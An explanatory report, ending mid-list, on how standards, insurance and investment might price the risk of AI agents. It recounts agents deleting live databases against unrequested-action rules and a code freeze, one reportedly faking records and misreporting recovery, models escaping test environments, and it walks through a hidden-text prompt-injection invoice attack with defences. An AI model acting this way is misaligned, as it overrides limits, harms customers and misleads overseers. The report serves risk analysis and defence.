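# Standards for AI agent safety, interoperability and reporting, and how insurers and investors price them

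## AI agents, technical standards, and who pays when an agent fails

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it, and acts through software tools with little human supervision. Businesses use agents to change software, answer customers, place orders and move money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) collects forecasts of the size of the agent market in 2030, which range from about a hundred billion dollars to several trillion. The paper's lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and several co-authors work for insurers.

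AI agents make mistakes that cost money. A technical standard is a published, agreed set of requirements against which a product or an organisation can be checked. Engineers write standards to make products safer or to make them work together, but insurers, investors and buyers can also use them to judge which products are likely to cause losses. If standards are a good guide to this, dangerous agents will cost more to insure, finance and sell than safe ones. Whether standards can have this effect depends on how agents fail, who bears the loss, and how insurers and investors put a figure on risk.

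### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

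The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete data at Railway, the company's cloud host. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume. The agent's prompt included a rule against destructive actions that the user had not requested, but no software enforced it.

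The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that customers can now undo such a deletion for 48 hours. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token made the broad one the easiest to end up with.

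The recovery matters for pricing the event. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But an insurer who settled the claim a week later would have paid for disruption and emergency labour, and probably little for lost records.

### Where the loss comes to rest

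The chain had six parties. Anthropic was the model provider. Anysphere was the agent developer, the company that adds tools and instructions to a model and sells the result. PocketOS was the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work, and Railway supplied the infrastructure. The rental firms were PocketOS's customers. The renters at the counter were third parties whose only contract in the chain was with the rental firm.

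Whoever suffers a loss bears it unless a contract or a court shifts it to someone else, and suppliers accept very little of it in their standard contracts. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in September 2026, a user who switches on automatic code execution accepts all the risks, including data loss. Any remaining liability is capped at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which bind the firms that buy its models, exclude liability for lost data and lost profits and cap other liability at twelve months' fees. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, which may not be the contract PocketOS had, makes customers responsible for their own backups, excludes liability for data loss and applies the same twelve-month cap, with exceptions for fraud, wilful misconduct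 and gross negligence.

Big customers can negotiate better terms, and a company's own master agreement takes precedence over Anysphere's terms. Suppliers also offer indemnities, which are promises to pay for outsiders' claims against the customer. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, note that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep sales up. Anthropic's indemnity is also exempt from the cap in its terms, but it covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not cover a rental firm's lawsuit over lost bookings.

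Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. A renter who missed a flight because they had no car could claim against the rental firm under the rental agreement. To claim against PocketOS, Anysphere or Anthropic, the renter would have to rely on liability law, for example by arguing that one of them failed to take reasonable care. How that law applies to AI agents is unsettled. Over the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and according to Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, nobody could yet say who was liable. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors and expects responsibility to fall on whoever instructed the agent and gave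 it its powers, which could still mean any of several people or companies.

So each company in the chain faces two kinds of loss. Trout and colleagues separate first-party losses, where an agent damages the policyholder's own data, operations or reputation, from legal liability, where it harms someone else who then sues. PocketOS's weekend of repair work was a first-party loss, while any claim by a rental firm would fall under legal liability. Insurers often sell cover for the two separately.

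### Four kinds of failure

An insurer also has to identify the cause of a failure, because a policy may pay for one cause and exclude another. Trout and colleagues sort agent failures into four kinds. They leave out failures where the agent simply lacks the ability, reasoning that firms do not deploy agents for jobs that agents cannot do.

A system is unreliable when it gives inconsistent results on similar tasks or breaks down under conditions it should have handled. The standard example is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy. A tribunal held the airline liable and made it honour the discount. The chatbot only answered questions, so it was barely an agent. An agent with access to the payment system could have made the same error and then issued the refund.

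In an alignment failure, the system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended, whether through misunderstanding or adversarial behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When the user, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, asked about recovery, the agent replied that restoring the data would not work. Lemkin tried it and it worked. Trout and colleagues add that the agent faked some 4,000 records to cover the deletion, a detail missing from Fortune's account. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made up its answer about recovery or lacked the right information. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between test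 and live databases.

Security vulnerabilities are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit because an agent acts autonomously or has access to tools. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. Trout and colleagues document the case of Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey with more than 40,000 users. An autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli and within two hours could read and write its database. That access included the prompts that governed Lilli's behavior, so an attacker could have altered the advice it gave consultants without changing the model.

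Multi-agent failures arise when agents interact. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers sent a manipulative email to two agents. Both recognised the attack and refused to comply. But to check who was really writing, they asked a chat account to vouch for itself, even though the attacker might already have controlled it. Each agent then took the other's agreement as confirmation. With a better forgery, two agents would have offered no more protection than one. This is a single case study in which the agents reached the right answer and nobody lost anything, so it is evidence of a weak check.

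The PocketOS deletion fits three of the four. The agent guessed that its command would affect only the staging copy (reliability), it took a drastic step that nobody had asked for (alignment), and it could do so because a token gave it far too much access (security). If a policy had covered errors but excluded security failures, the insurer and the policyholder would have disputed whether it covered the loss.

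### Standards and the words around them

After the deletion, Crane proposed that a destructive command should need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. In a technical standard, this rule would be a requirement that a product either meets or fails. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, is a standard of this kind. The same rule would be advice in a framework such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends practices but has no pass or fail criteria.

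A protocol is a set of agreed message formats and rules that let separate software systems work together. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to connect to outside tools. Railway runs its own MCP server. An agent can follow a protocol perfectly and still send a command to delete the wrong database.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a coding agent real bug reports from open-source projects and measures the share it fixes. It sets no passing score, and skill at fixing bugs is poor evidence of what an agent will do with an access token it comes across.

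The remaining three terms, audit, certification and accreditation, concern the people who check. An audit is an independent examination, such as the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Certification often follows an audit, as Tomei and colleagues explain, and is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. One example is the UL mark on electrical goods, which comes from Underwriters Laboratories, a body that property insurers helped to found in 1894 when electric wiring was starting fires. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent, and in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service grants it. By one estimate in Trout and colleagues, more than 500 British firms sell assurance for AI, and few if any are accredited by that service. Buyers therefore have little way to tell whether a report from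 one of these firms is careful.

### How insurers and investors treat risk

An insurer takes a fixed payment, the premium, and agrees to pay for certain losses. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a coding agent, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of a $500,000 loss. Each firm pays the first $25,000 of any loss, called the deductible. The insurer pays the other $475,000, so its expected payout is $4,750 per firm per year. The premium must be higher than that, because the insurer adds a loading for its costs, its capital and the chance that its 1% estimate is wrong. The policy also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay. With a limit of $1 million, a firm that loses $3 million bears most of the loss itself.

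Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. A reinsurer takes a share of an insurer's losses, or the part above an agreed total, which protects the insurer in a year when many customers claim at once. That could easily happen with agents, since three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

If half the firms are careful, with a 0.5% chance of loss, and half are careless, with a 1.5% chance, the average is still 1%. An insurer who cannot tell them apart charges everyone for the average, $4,750 before loading, although a careful firm costs it $2,375 and a careless one $7,125. Some careful firms will decide that the cover is poor value. If half of the careful firms leave, the expected payout per remaining firm rises to about $5,540, the premium rises too, and more of the careful firms leave. Economists call this adverse selection, and a standard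 would help to stop it if passing the standard actually distinguished careful firms from careless ones.

Moral hazard arises after a policy is sold, because a firm with generous cover has less reason to pay an engineer to review its token permissions. One purpose of deductibles is to preserve some of that incentive, and premiums that track risk also help. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial property owners who responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs and accepting higher deductibles. But agents change faster than roofs, which an insurer can expect to find much the same six months after an inspection. The length of task that agents can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, and new uses and weaknesses appear at a similar pace.

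Investors face the same uncertainty from the other side, since they share in the gains as well as the losses. Their starting point is the expected return, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. The cost of capital is the return they demand before they will fund a company, and it rises with the risk they see. Due diligence is the investigation they make before committing money. Tomei and colleagues write the trade-off as a formula:

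RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value of an investment, E(X) its expected return, σ(X) the standard deviation of the return (how widely outcomes spread around the average), and λ a measure of how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. If two agent developers each have an expected profit of $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million for one and $12 million for the other, an investor whose λ is 0.5 values the first at $8 million and the second at $4 million. An investor caught up in enthusiasm for AI behaves as if λ were close to zero and values the two almost equally.

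The formula is a simplification. Standard deviation counts an unusually good year as risk just as it counts a ruinous one, and Tomei and colleagues warn that this measure may miss fines, lawsuits and ethical breaches. E(X) covers only what the investor stands to gain or lose. The harm to people who waited at rental counters that Saturday appears in PocketOS's accounts only if someone can make PocketOS pay for it, and it hardly appears in Anysphere's accounts while Anysphere's cap holds.

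## How a standard can turn a technical risk into a price

In January 2025, Tomei and colleagues argued that markets can help govern AI, though they did not claim that market forces alone can protect the public. They pointed out that companies already buy insurance, hire auditors, set conditions for suppliers (procurement) and investigate a business before investing in it (due diligence). In each case, someone with money at stake assesses an AI system's risk and changes the terms of a deal accordingly.

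The paper's examples come mostly from outside AI. After the pandemic drew attention to its weak encryption, the video-call company Zoom hired outside security firms to examine its systems and then introduced end-to-end encryption. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP lost $105 billion in market value, and the paper credits investors with forcing the company to disclose more about its risks. Both companies acted after the trouble was public, so the cases are good evidence that companies respond to financial pressure, but weaker evidence that auditors or investors spot dangers in advance, which anyone pricing an AI agent has to do.

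Tomei and colleagues think insurers lack comparable information, because an insurer cannot compare two AI products if their makers report different things in different ways. They propose seven areas for standard disclosure.

| Area | What a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Where training data came from, and how the company collected and labelled it |
| Energy | Data-centre efficiency, energy sources and the renewable share |
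| Computing power | Quarterly spending on each stage of training, on safety work and on running the model |
| Intended behaviour | How the model should behave, and the methods for getting it to do so |
| Interpretability | Techniques for explaining outputs, the model's architecture and its known biases |
| Open-source practices | Released code, data and methods, licensing rules and possible dangerous uses |
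| Adversarial testing | The scale, frequency and results of attempts to make the model fail |

This list suits companies that make large models. An insurer covering PocketOS would have needed to know what the agent's access tokens could do, whether a deletion required confirmation and where the backups were. The energy use of Anthropic's data centres would have been of little use to it. Adversarial testing is the item on the list that comes closest to what the insurer needed, and the paper also suggests reporting error rates and incidents.

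For disclosure to make agents safer by way of prices, five things have to be true:

1. Agent failures cost someone money.
2. The standard measures something that predicts those losses.
3. Someone can verify the measurement.
4. The party that pays sees the result and uses it.
5. The difference in price exceeds the cost of the safeguards.

Tomei and colleagues do not lay their case out this way, but it needs all five.

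### Careful and careless firms

Suppose equal numbers of careful and careless firms use agents. A careful firm has a 2% annual chance of losing $1 million, and a careless firm has a 20% chance, so their expected annual losses are $20,000 and $200,000. Each firm knows which kind it is, but the insurer does not. This example leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

The insurer charges everyone the average, $110,000. The most a careful firm would pay depends on how badly the loss would hurt it. A careful firm worth $1.2 million with logarithmic utility (a textbook assumption that losing half your money hurts equally whether you are rich or poor) would pay at most about $42,000 for insurance. So the careful firms leave, and the insurer has to raise its price to $200,000 for the careless ones that remain.

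Even if the careful firms stayed, a single price would give a careless firm no reason to improve, because it would pay $110,000 either way. It would have more reason to improve without insurance, because doing so would cut its own expected losses by $180,000.

If the insurer now uses a certificate that 90% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms can pass, then of every 100 certified firms, 90 are careful and 10 are careless. Their average expected loss is $38,000, so the insurer charges each of them that amount. The proportions are reversed among uncertified firms, which pay $182,000 each. Allowing for the chance of a wrong result, a careful firm pays $52,400 on average and a careless one $167,600. Becoming careful therefore saves a firm an average of $115,200 a year, or 64% of the $180,000 reduction in its expected loss.

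The average saving is smaller than the true difference in risk because the test's errors reduce it twice. Becoming careful raises a firm's chance of passing by only 80 percentage points, and passing lowers the price by only 80% of the true difference, since some careless firms pass and some careful firms fail. The average saving is therefore 64% of the difference (0.8 × 0.8). With a weaker test, which 70% of careful firms and 30% of careless firms pass, it would be only 16%, or $28,800.

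The prices also depend on how common careful firms are. Trout and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. If one firm in five is careful, the same certificate produces prices of about $75,400 for certified firms and $195,100 for the rest, because careless firms now make up almost a third of those that pass. The saving from becoming careful falls to about $95,800. A careful firm in this example would not pay as much as $75,400, so the certified market would unravel too. A certificate therefore has to be more accurate when good practice is rare, as is likely when a technology is new.

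### Lemons, signals and deductibles

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) described the same kind of unravelling among used cars. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' paper on the Nobel prize Akerlof shared, explains when it happens. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only the price of an average car. If owners of good cars value them at more than that price, they keep them, and only the bad cars (the "lemons") are left for sale. In insurance the buyer knows more than the seller, but the careful firm that refuses to pay $110,000 is in the same position as the owner of a good car.

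Real markets do not always unravel. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that studies of car insurance have had mixed results. Some found adverse selection, but Chiappori and Salanié (2000) found no sign that riskier drivers chose better cover. The theory also assumes that customers know their own risk, but a firm that started using agents a few months ago may know little about its own. If neither the firm nor the insurer knows the risk, careful firms have less reason to leave the market, and both sides would learn from a test.

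*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines what the better-informed side can do about the problem. In its model, employers can see job applicants' education but not their productivity. Education teaches nothing useful, but productive people need less effort, time or money to get it. They can therefore get enough to set themselves apart, and employers pay them more. This works only if less productive people would need sufficiently more effort, time or money to get the same education.

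The cost of applying for a certificate can also deter careless firms. Suppose that only careful firms apply. Certified cover then costs $20,000, and uncertified cover costs about $183,600 because the uncertified group includes the tenth of careful firms that fail the test. Passing therefore saves a firm about $163,600. A careless firm with a 10% chance of passing would pay up to $16,400 to apply, while a careful firm with a 90% chance would pay up to about $147,000. An application cost between those two figures keeps careless firms away while careful firms still apply. But if applying is nearly free and firms can retake the test, the certificate loses most of its value, because 41% of careless firms would pass within five independent attempts.

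Spence assumed that education teaches nothing, and a certificate could likewise sort firms correctly without reducing the number of accidents. Firms would then pay for the tests, and the only result would be that premiums were divided differently among them. A certificate prevents losses if careless firms become more careful in order to pass, or if one of its requirements, such as confirmation before deletions, itself makes agents safer.

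Some buyers can also judge quality for themselves. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who have direct but imperfect information about applicants. Some of the most able workers then skip the education, and the better-informed employers hire them at a profit. An insurer with its own engineers could likewise identify careful firms that never applied for a certificate, so a missing certificate would be weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems.

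Insurers can also sort customers without a test by offering a choice of policies. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed that a single policy for everyone cannot last in their model, because a rival can always attract the low-risk customers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. If the market settles, high-risk customers buy full cover at a high price and low-risk customers buy partial cover at a low one. The partial policy must limit cover enough that high-risk customers do not want it.

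With the figures above, careful firms pay about $6,000 for that policy, which covers only $298,000 of a $1 million loss because careless firms would buy it too if it covered more. Careless firms pay $200,000 for full cover. The careful firms bear the other $702,000 of a loss themselves solely because careless firms exist, and the careless firms gain nothing from it. A perfect certificate would let careful firms buy full cover for $20,000. With the certificate that has 10% errors, full cover would cost them $38,000, and a careful firm with the assumed preferences would rather have the limited policy. An insurer might therefore do better with a large deductible than with a mediocre test.

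Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that a competitive market may never settle, particularly if high-risk customers are few or not very different from the rest. That result depends on what insurers know about each other's sales. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later showed that a stable outcome always exists if insurers and customers can choose what to disclose. In that outcome, everyone buys the same policy, and high-risk customers also buy a second, undisclosed policy at a price that reflects their own risk.

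### Whether the five conditions hold for AI agents

Agent failures cost money, and the largest losses are growing. Trout and colleagues contrast the refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot with a 2025 lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that false statements in Google's AI search results lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. But a premium reflects only the losses the insurer may have to pay. If half the losses in the example fell on outsiders who could not recover them, becoming careful would save a firm $57,600 instead of $115,200, even though it would prevent the same amount of harm.

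The link is weakest for catastrophes, which insurance policies typically exclude. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurers could do most to restrain developers of the most advanced models through a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. The paper considers this unlikely unless a government requires the insurance and designs the requirement carefully.

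It is much less certain whether standards predict losses. Firms do differ in measurable ways. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability and age. The results varied greatly, apparently because some developers had better safeguards. Putting a dollar value on these differences is harder. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that earlier proposals for insuring agents treated the loss model as outside the contract, and it sets out to connect agents' observable behaviour to the losses a policy would cover.

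Insurers have priced new technologies with little data before. In the 1970s, according to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the period had estimated one in 20,000. An insurer who is accurate to within a factor of ten could set a reasonable average price but still be unable to tell the careful firm in the example from the careless one, because their risks differ by that same factor.

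Verification is easier than prediction, but it takes more than a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues report that firms often answer insurers' questionnaires wrongly, some by mistake and some on purpose. Test scores can also mislead. Tomei and colleagues cite researchers who documented 43 questionable practices that make AI systems look more capable than they are. Testing by a competent, independent outsider avoids some of these problems, but it has to be repeated, since a firm can change its agent's model or permissions the week after passing. Insurers can give firms a reason to maintain their controls between tests. In cyber insurance, for example, a lapsed or misrepresented certificate can give the insurer grounds to dispute a claim.

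Insurers still have to use the result, and most do not yet ask for one. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that were never priced for it. An insurer that does not know it covers an agent will not give a discount for a safer one. Spence's model of the job market shows how this can persist. If employers do not expect education to indicate productivity, they pay everyone the same wage, so nobody gets educated and the employers never see evidence that they were wrong. A new certificate could fail in the same way even if it were accurate.

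Competition is another obstacle. Trout and colleagues argue that cyber insurers competing for customers when prices were low lacked the leverage to require basic controls such as multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. The insurers could easily have verified this control, but a customer who disliked the requirement could switch to a rival without it. Ransomware losses then surged, and premiums rose abruptly in 2020 and 2021.

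Finally, the saving has to exceed the cost of the safeguards. In the example, a firm saves $115,200 by becoming careful, so it will do so if the safeguards cost $50,000 a year but not if they cost $150,000. The change would prevent $180,000 of losses, so safeguards that cost between $115,200 and $180,000 are worth having, but the firm will not buy them.

Actual discounts suggest a smaller incentive than in the example, where certified firms pay 79% less than uncertified ones. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted recommended practices got 15% to 25% off their malpractice premiums, and that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering reports. With a discount of 25% to 40% on $182,000, becoming careful would save about $36,000 to $58,000 on average. This comparison is rough, because the gap between good and bad operators may well be narrower in anaesthesia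 and nuclear power than the tenfold difference assumed here.

Safeguards also vary in cost. A confirmation step before deletions takes little programming, while requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the reason for using an agent. Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs cut a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%, which implies that compliance already took a tenth of its revenue. That research concerns compliance in general, but it explains why they want disclosure requirements to depend on a company's size.

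### What the investor's formula leaves out

Investors do not charge premiums. They respond to risk by paying less for a company or by refusing to fund it. The formula from Tomei and colleagues deducts the standard deviation of the return, multiplied by λ, the investor's dislike of uncertainty:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

The expected return, E(X), normally leaves out harm to outsiders. A law that made the company pay for that harm would bring it into E(X). An investor could also choose to count it, but competitors who did not would outbid that investor for the same shares.

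Standard deviation also describes rare disasters poorly. Suppose one company is equally likely to earn $0.5 million or $19.5 million in a year. Another earns $10.3 million almost every year, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs it $300 million. Both have an expected profit of $10 million and a standard deviation of about $9.5 million, so at a λ of 0.5 both are worth about $5.3 million, even though only the second could bankrupt its owners. Past profits are also unlikely to reveal this risk. The second company has a 99% chance of going ten years without an accident, and in that case an investor who estimated its standard deviation from those years would get zero.

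Tomei and colleagues then add the effect of disclosure, by letting λ depend on how much less investors know than the company does:

λ(I) = λ₀ · exp(s · I)

The information gap I is zero when the company discloses everything, and λ₀ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty in that case. As the gap grows, investors become more cautious if the sensitivity s is positive and bolder if it is negative, as when people buy into a boom they do not understand. The paper plots both cases, with s at 0.5 and −0.5, but does not estimate s.

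The sign of s determines whether a company would want to disclose anything. Suppose a developer has an expected profit of $10 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, and λ₀ is 0.5. With full disclosure, the company is worth $8 million. With an information gap of 2 and s at 0.5, it is worth about $4.6 million, so disclosure would raise its value by $3.4 million. With the same gap and s at −0.5, it is worth about $9.3 million, so disclosure would cost it $1.3 million. Voluntary disclosure would therefore work in a cautious market, where s is positive, but not in an overexcited one, where s is negative and investors need the information more.

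As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, investors in a new sector may be unable to tell strong firms from weak ones, and so overvalue the weak ones. Weak firms then sell shares and grow, while strong firms hold back because their shares are undervalued. The sector gradually fills with weak firms until investors notice and prices fall.

The equation has another gap that matters particularly for standards, because it links information only to the investor's attitude to risk, λ. A real test result should also raise or lower the investor's estimates of profit and loss, E(X) and σ(X). If s is positive and an investor updates only λ, a developer who reveals that its agent deletes one database in every hundred becomes more valuable simply for disclosing it.

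## Safety and security standards: what they require and what passing shows

AI standards check how a company manages its AI systems, which safeguards a product has, or how the product behaves in tests. In PocketOS's case, a management standard would have required someone to assess the risk of letting a coding agent near live systems. A safeguard standard could have required a confirmation step before deletions. A standard with a pass mark could have required the agent to finish 10,000 trial tasks without deleting anything outside its instructions.

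Management standards suit almost any company and go out of date slowly, since assessing risks is sensible whatever the technology. But two companies can both comply and have very different safeguards, so compliance is weak evidence that either one's agent is safe. Safeguard standards are more specific, although a company may install a required safeguard badly, and next year's agents may need a different one. Standards that set a pass mark come closest to measuring risk, as long as the tests resemble real use. For example, the European standard for cycle helmets requires that the deceleration of a dummy head inside the helmet not exceed 250 g in a drop test.

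### The four main texts

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. A company that follows it sets an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside body then certifies the company in two stages, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. In the first, auditors spend a day or two reading documents and meeting the people in charge. In the second, usually four to twelve weeks later, they test whether the management system works in practice. They might check that someone reviewed the risks of a new agent before launch, but their job doesn't include attacking the agent to see what it does.

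The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises its AI Risk Management Framework around four activities: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A company can follow the framework, but nobody can certify that it has. In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists risks specific to that technology and suggests actions for each.

STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body that runs a public registry where technology companies publish evidence about their security. Its requirements come from the AI Controls Matrix, a long list that mixes management duties with technical safeguards. The first item in the alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, for example, is a duty to write, approve and maintain policies on auditing. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has the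 auditor check legal compliance by reviewing the company's list of obligations, existing certificates, contracts and records of tests that somebody else ran.

AIUC-1 is the only one of the four standards written specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's 51 requirements, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Most prescribe safeguards, and several require tests by outside experts at least every three months. None sets a maximum failure rate for the agent.

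| | Issuer | What it covers | Version and revision | Testing of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | A company's management of AI | First edition, December 2023; review every five years | The company chooses its own tests |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | Advice on managing AI risk | Version 1.0, January 2023; formal review due by 2028 | Recommended |
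| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Management and safeguards, by role in the supply chain | Version 1.1 of the matrix; first version July 2025 | Auditors examine test records |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a private company | Safeguards and behaviour of a particular agent | Release of 15 July 2026; quarterly revision | Outside tests at least every three months |

The difference in revision cycles matters because agents change so fast. ISO/IEC 42001 predates most of the agents that companies now use. This does little harm to a management standard, but a list of technical safeguards would soon be out of date. Quarterly revision makes certifications harder to compare, because companies certified in January and July have met different requirements. An insurer needs to know which release each one passed.

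Organisations have begun to link these standards. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in its registry could add a mark showing that they also hold an AIUC-1 certificate. In October, the American accountants' body AICPA launched a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' long-established report on how a service company protects its customers' data (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check for ISO/IEC 42001 as well, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation around it.

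### Invented answers

An airline's support agent might invent a refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did. Engineers call this hallucination, and all four texts address it.

Control 6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers verification and validation, the checks that a system does what it should. The airline must define and document its checks and set criteria for using them, but it chooses the checks and the criteria itself. For example, it could decide that one wrong answer in 200 is acceptable. An auditor would look at whether the airline made that decision properly and kept to it.

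NIST's generative AI profile uses the word "confabulation", which the software-quality reference site arc42 explains as the confident presentation of false content. The profile suggests, but does not require, verifying the sources and citations in a system's answers, both before release and during use.

The relevant control in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is AIS-09, on output validation. It requires the airline to have a way to check what the model produces and to stop or correct unwanted output. This is more specific than the ISO control because the check has to act on the answers themselves. But AIS-09 covers every kind of unwanted output, so the airline might spend more effort filtering offensive language than testing for false refund policies.

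AIUC-1 has three requirements on hallucinations. D001 requires safeguards against them, such as fact-checking, citations for factual claims and warnings on uncertain answers. D002 requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months. E003 requires a plan for responding to hallucinations that cost customers a substantial amount of money, including who is responsible and how the company will remedy the harm.

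The evidence for D001 is also fairly concrete. Prediction Guard, which sells a product for this purpose, quotes the first item as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". A groundedness check compares the agent's answer with a trusted source before the customer sees it. The airline's agent might draft a reply promising a refund within 90 days, and the check would look for that promise in the airline's policy. If the promise wasn't there, the software could block the reply or pass it to a person.

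Such a check is itself a probabilistic judgment, and it can't catch errors in the source. If the airline forgets to remove last year's policy from its files, an answer based on it will pass. The check also covers only answers, so it misses an invention that an agent acts on but never puts into an answer. The PocketOS agent, for example, assumed that its command would affect only the staging copy and sent the command straight to Railway. Requirement D003, which restricts which tools an agent may use and how, is a better defence against that kind of invention.

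To an insurer, the airline's ISO/IEC 42001 certification is evidence that the airline has considered the problem and decided what to do about it. An AIUC-1 certificate is evidence that a particular safeguard exists and that outsiders have tested the agent. The insurer would have to request the test report separately to learn how often the agent still invents a policy.

### A planted instruction

Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices that arrive by email. An attacker could attempt a prompt injection by sending an invoice with a line of white text on a white background that tells the agent to search the mailbox for bank details and send them to an outside address. A clerk would see an ordinary invoice, but the agent's model receives the hidden line in the same stream of text as the company's instructions. The model cannot reliably tell the two apart, so it may follow the attacker's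 instructions.

AIUC-1 has requirements for several stages of this attack. B005 covers filters that block hostile text before it reaches the model, and B002 covers monitoring for attempts that get through. A003 limits the data the agent can reach, and B006 and D003 limit the services it can contact and the actions it can take. B001 and D004 require outside testing, which includes planting instructions like this one.

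Filters help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of hostile messages and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Limits on what data an agent can access and what actions it can take still apply when a hostile message has misled the model, so an agent without access to bank details cannot leak them.

The second approach is an old rule in computer security called least privilege. In AIUC's wording, an agent should have "no greater access than required for its approved task". The invoice agent needs to read incoming invoices and enter them in the accounts, but it doesn't need access to the rest of the mailbox. Any confirmations it sends could be limited to suppliers already on file. With those limits, the hidden line would fail even if the model followed it.

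Least privilege also reduces the size of a loss. A successful attack on a support agent exposes one record if the agent can open only the record of the customer it is talking to, but might expose 50,000 if it can search the whole database. The agent could get the same score in both cases on a test that counts successful attacks, although it is far riskier to insure with the wider access.

Someone has to work out what each task requires and keep the permissions up to date, and PocketOS's token shows how easily this goes wrong. Some jobs also need broad access. For example, an assistant that answers a manager's confidential mail must be able to read it and send replies.

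For such cases, Meta proposed the "rule of two" in October 2025. It starts from three properties that an agent may have:

- It reads material that an outsider could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

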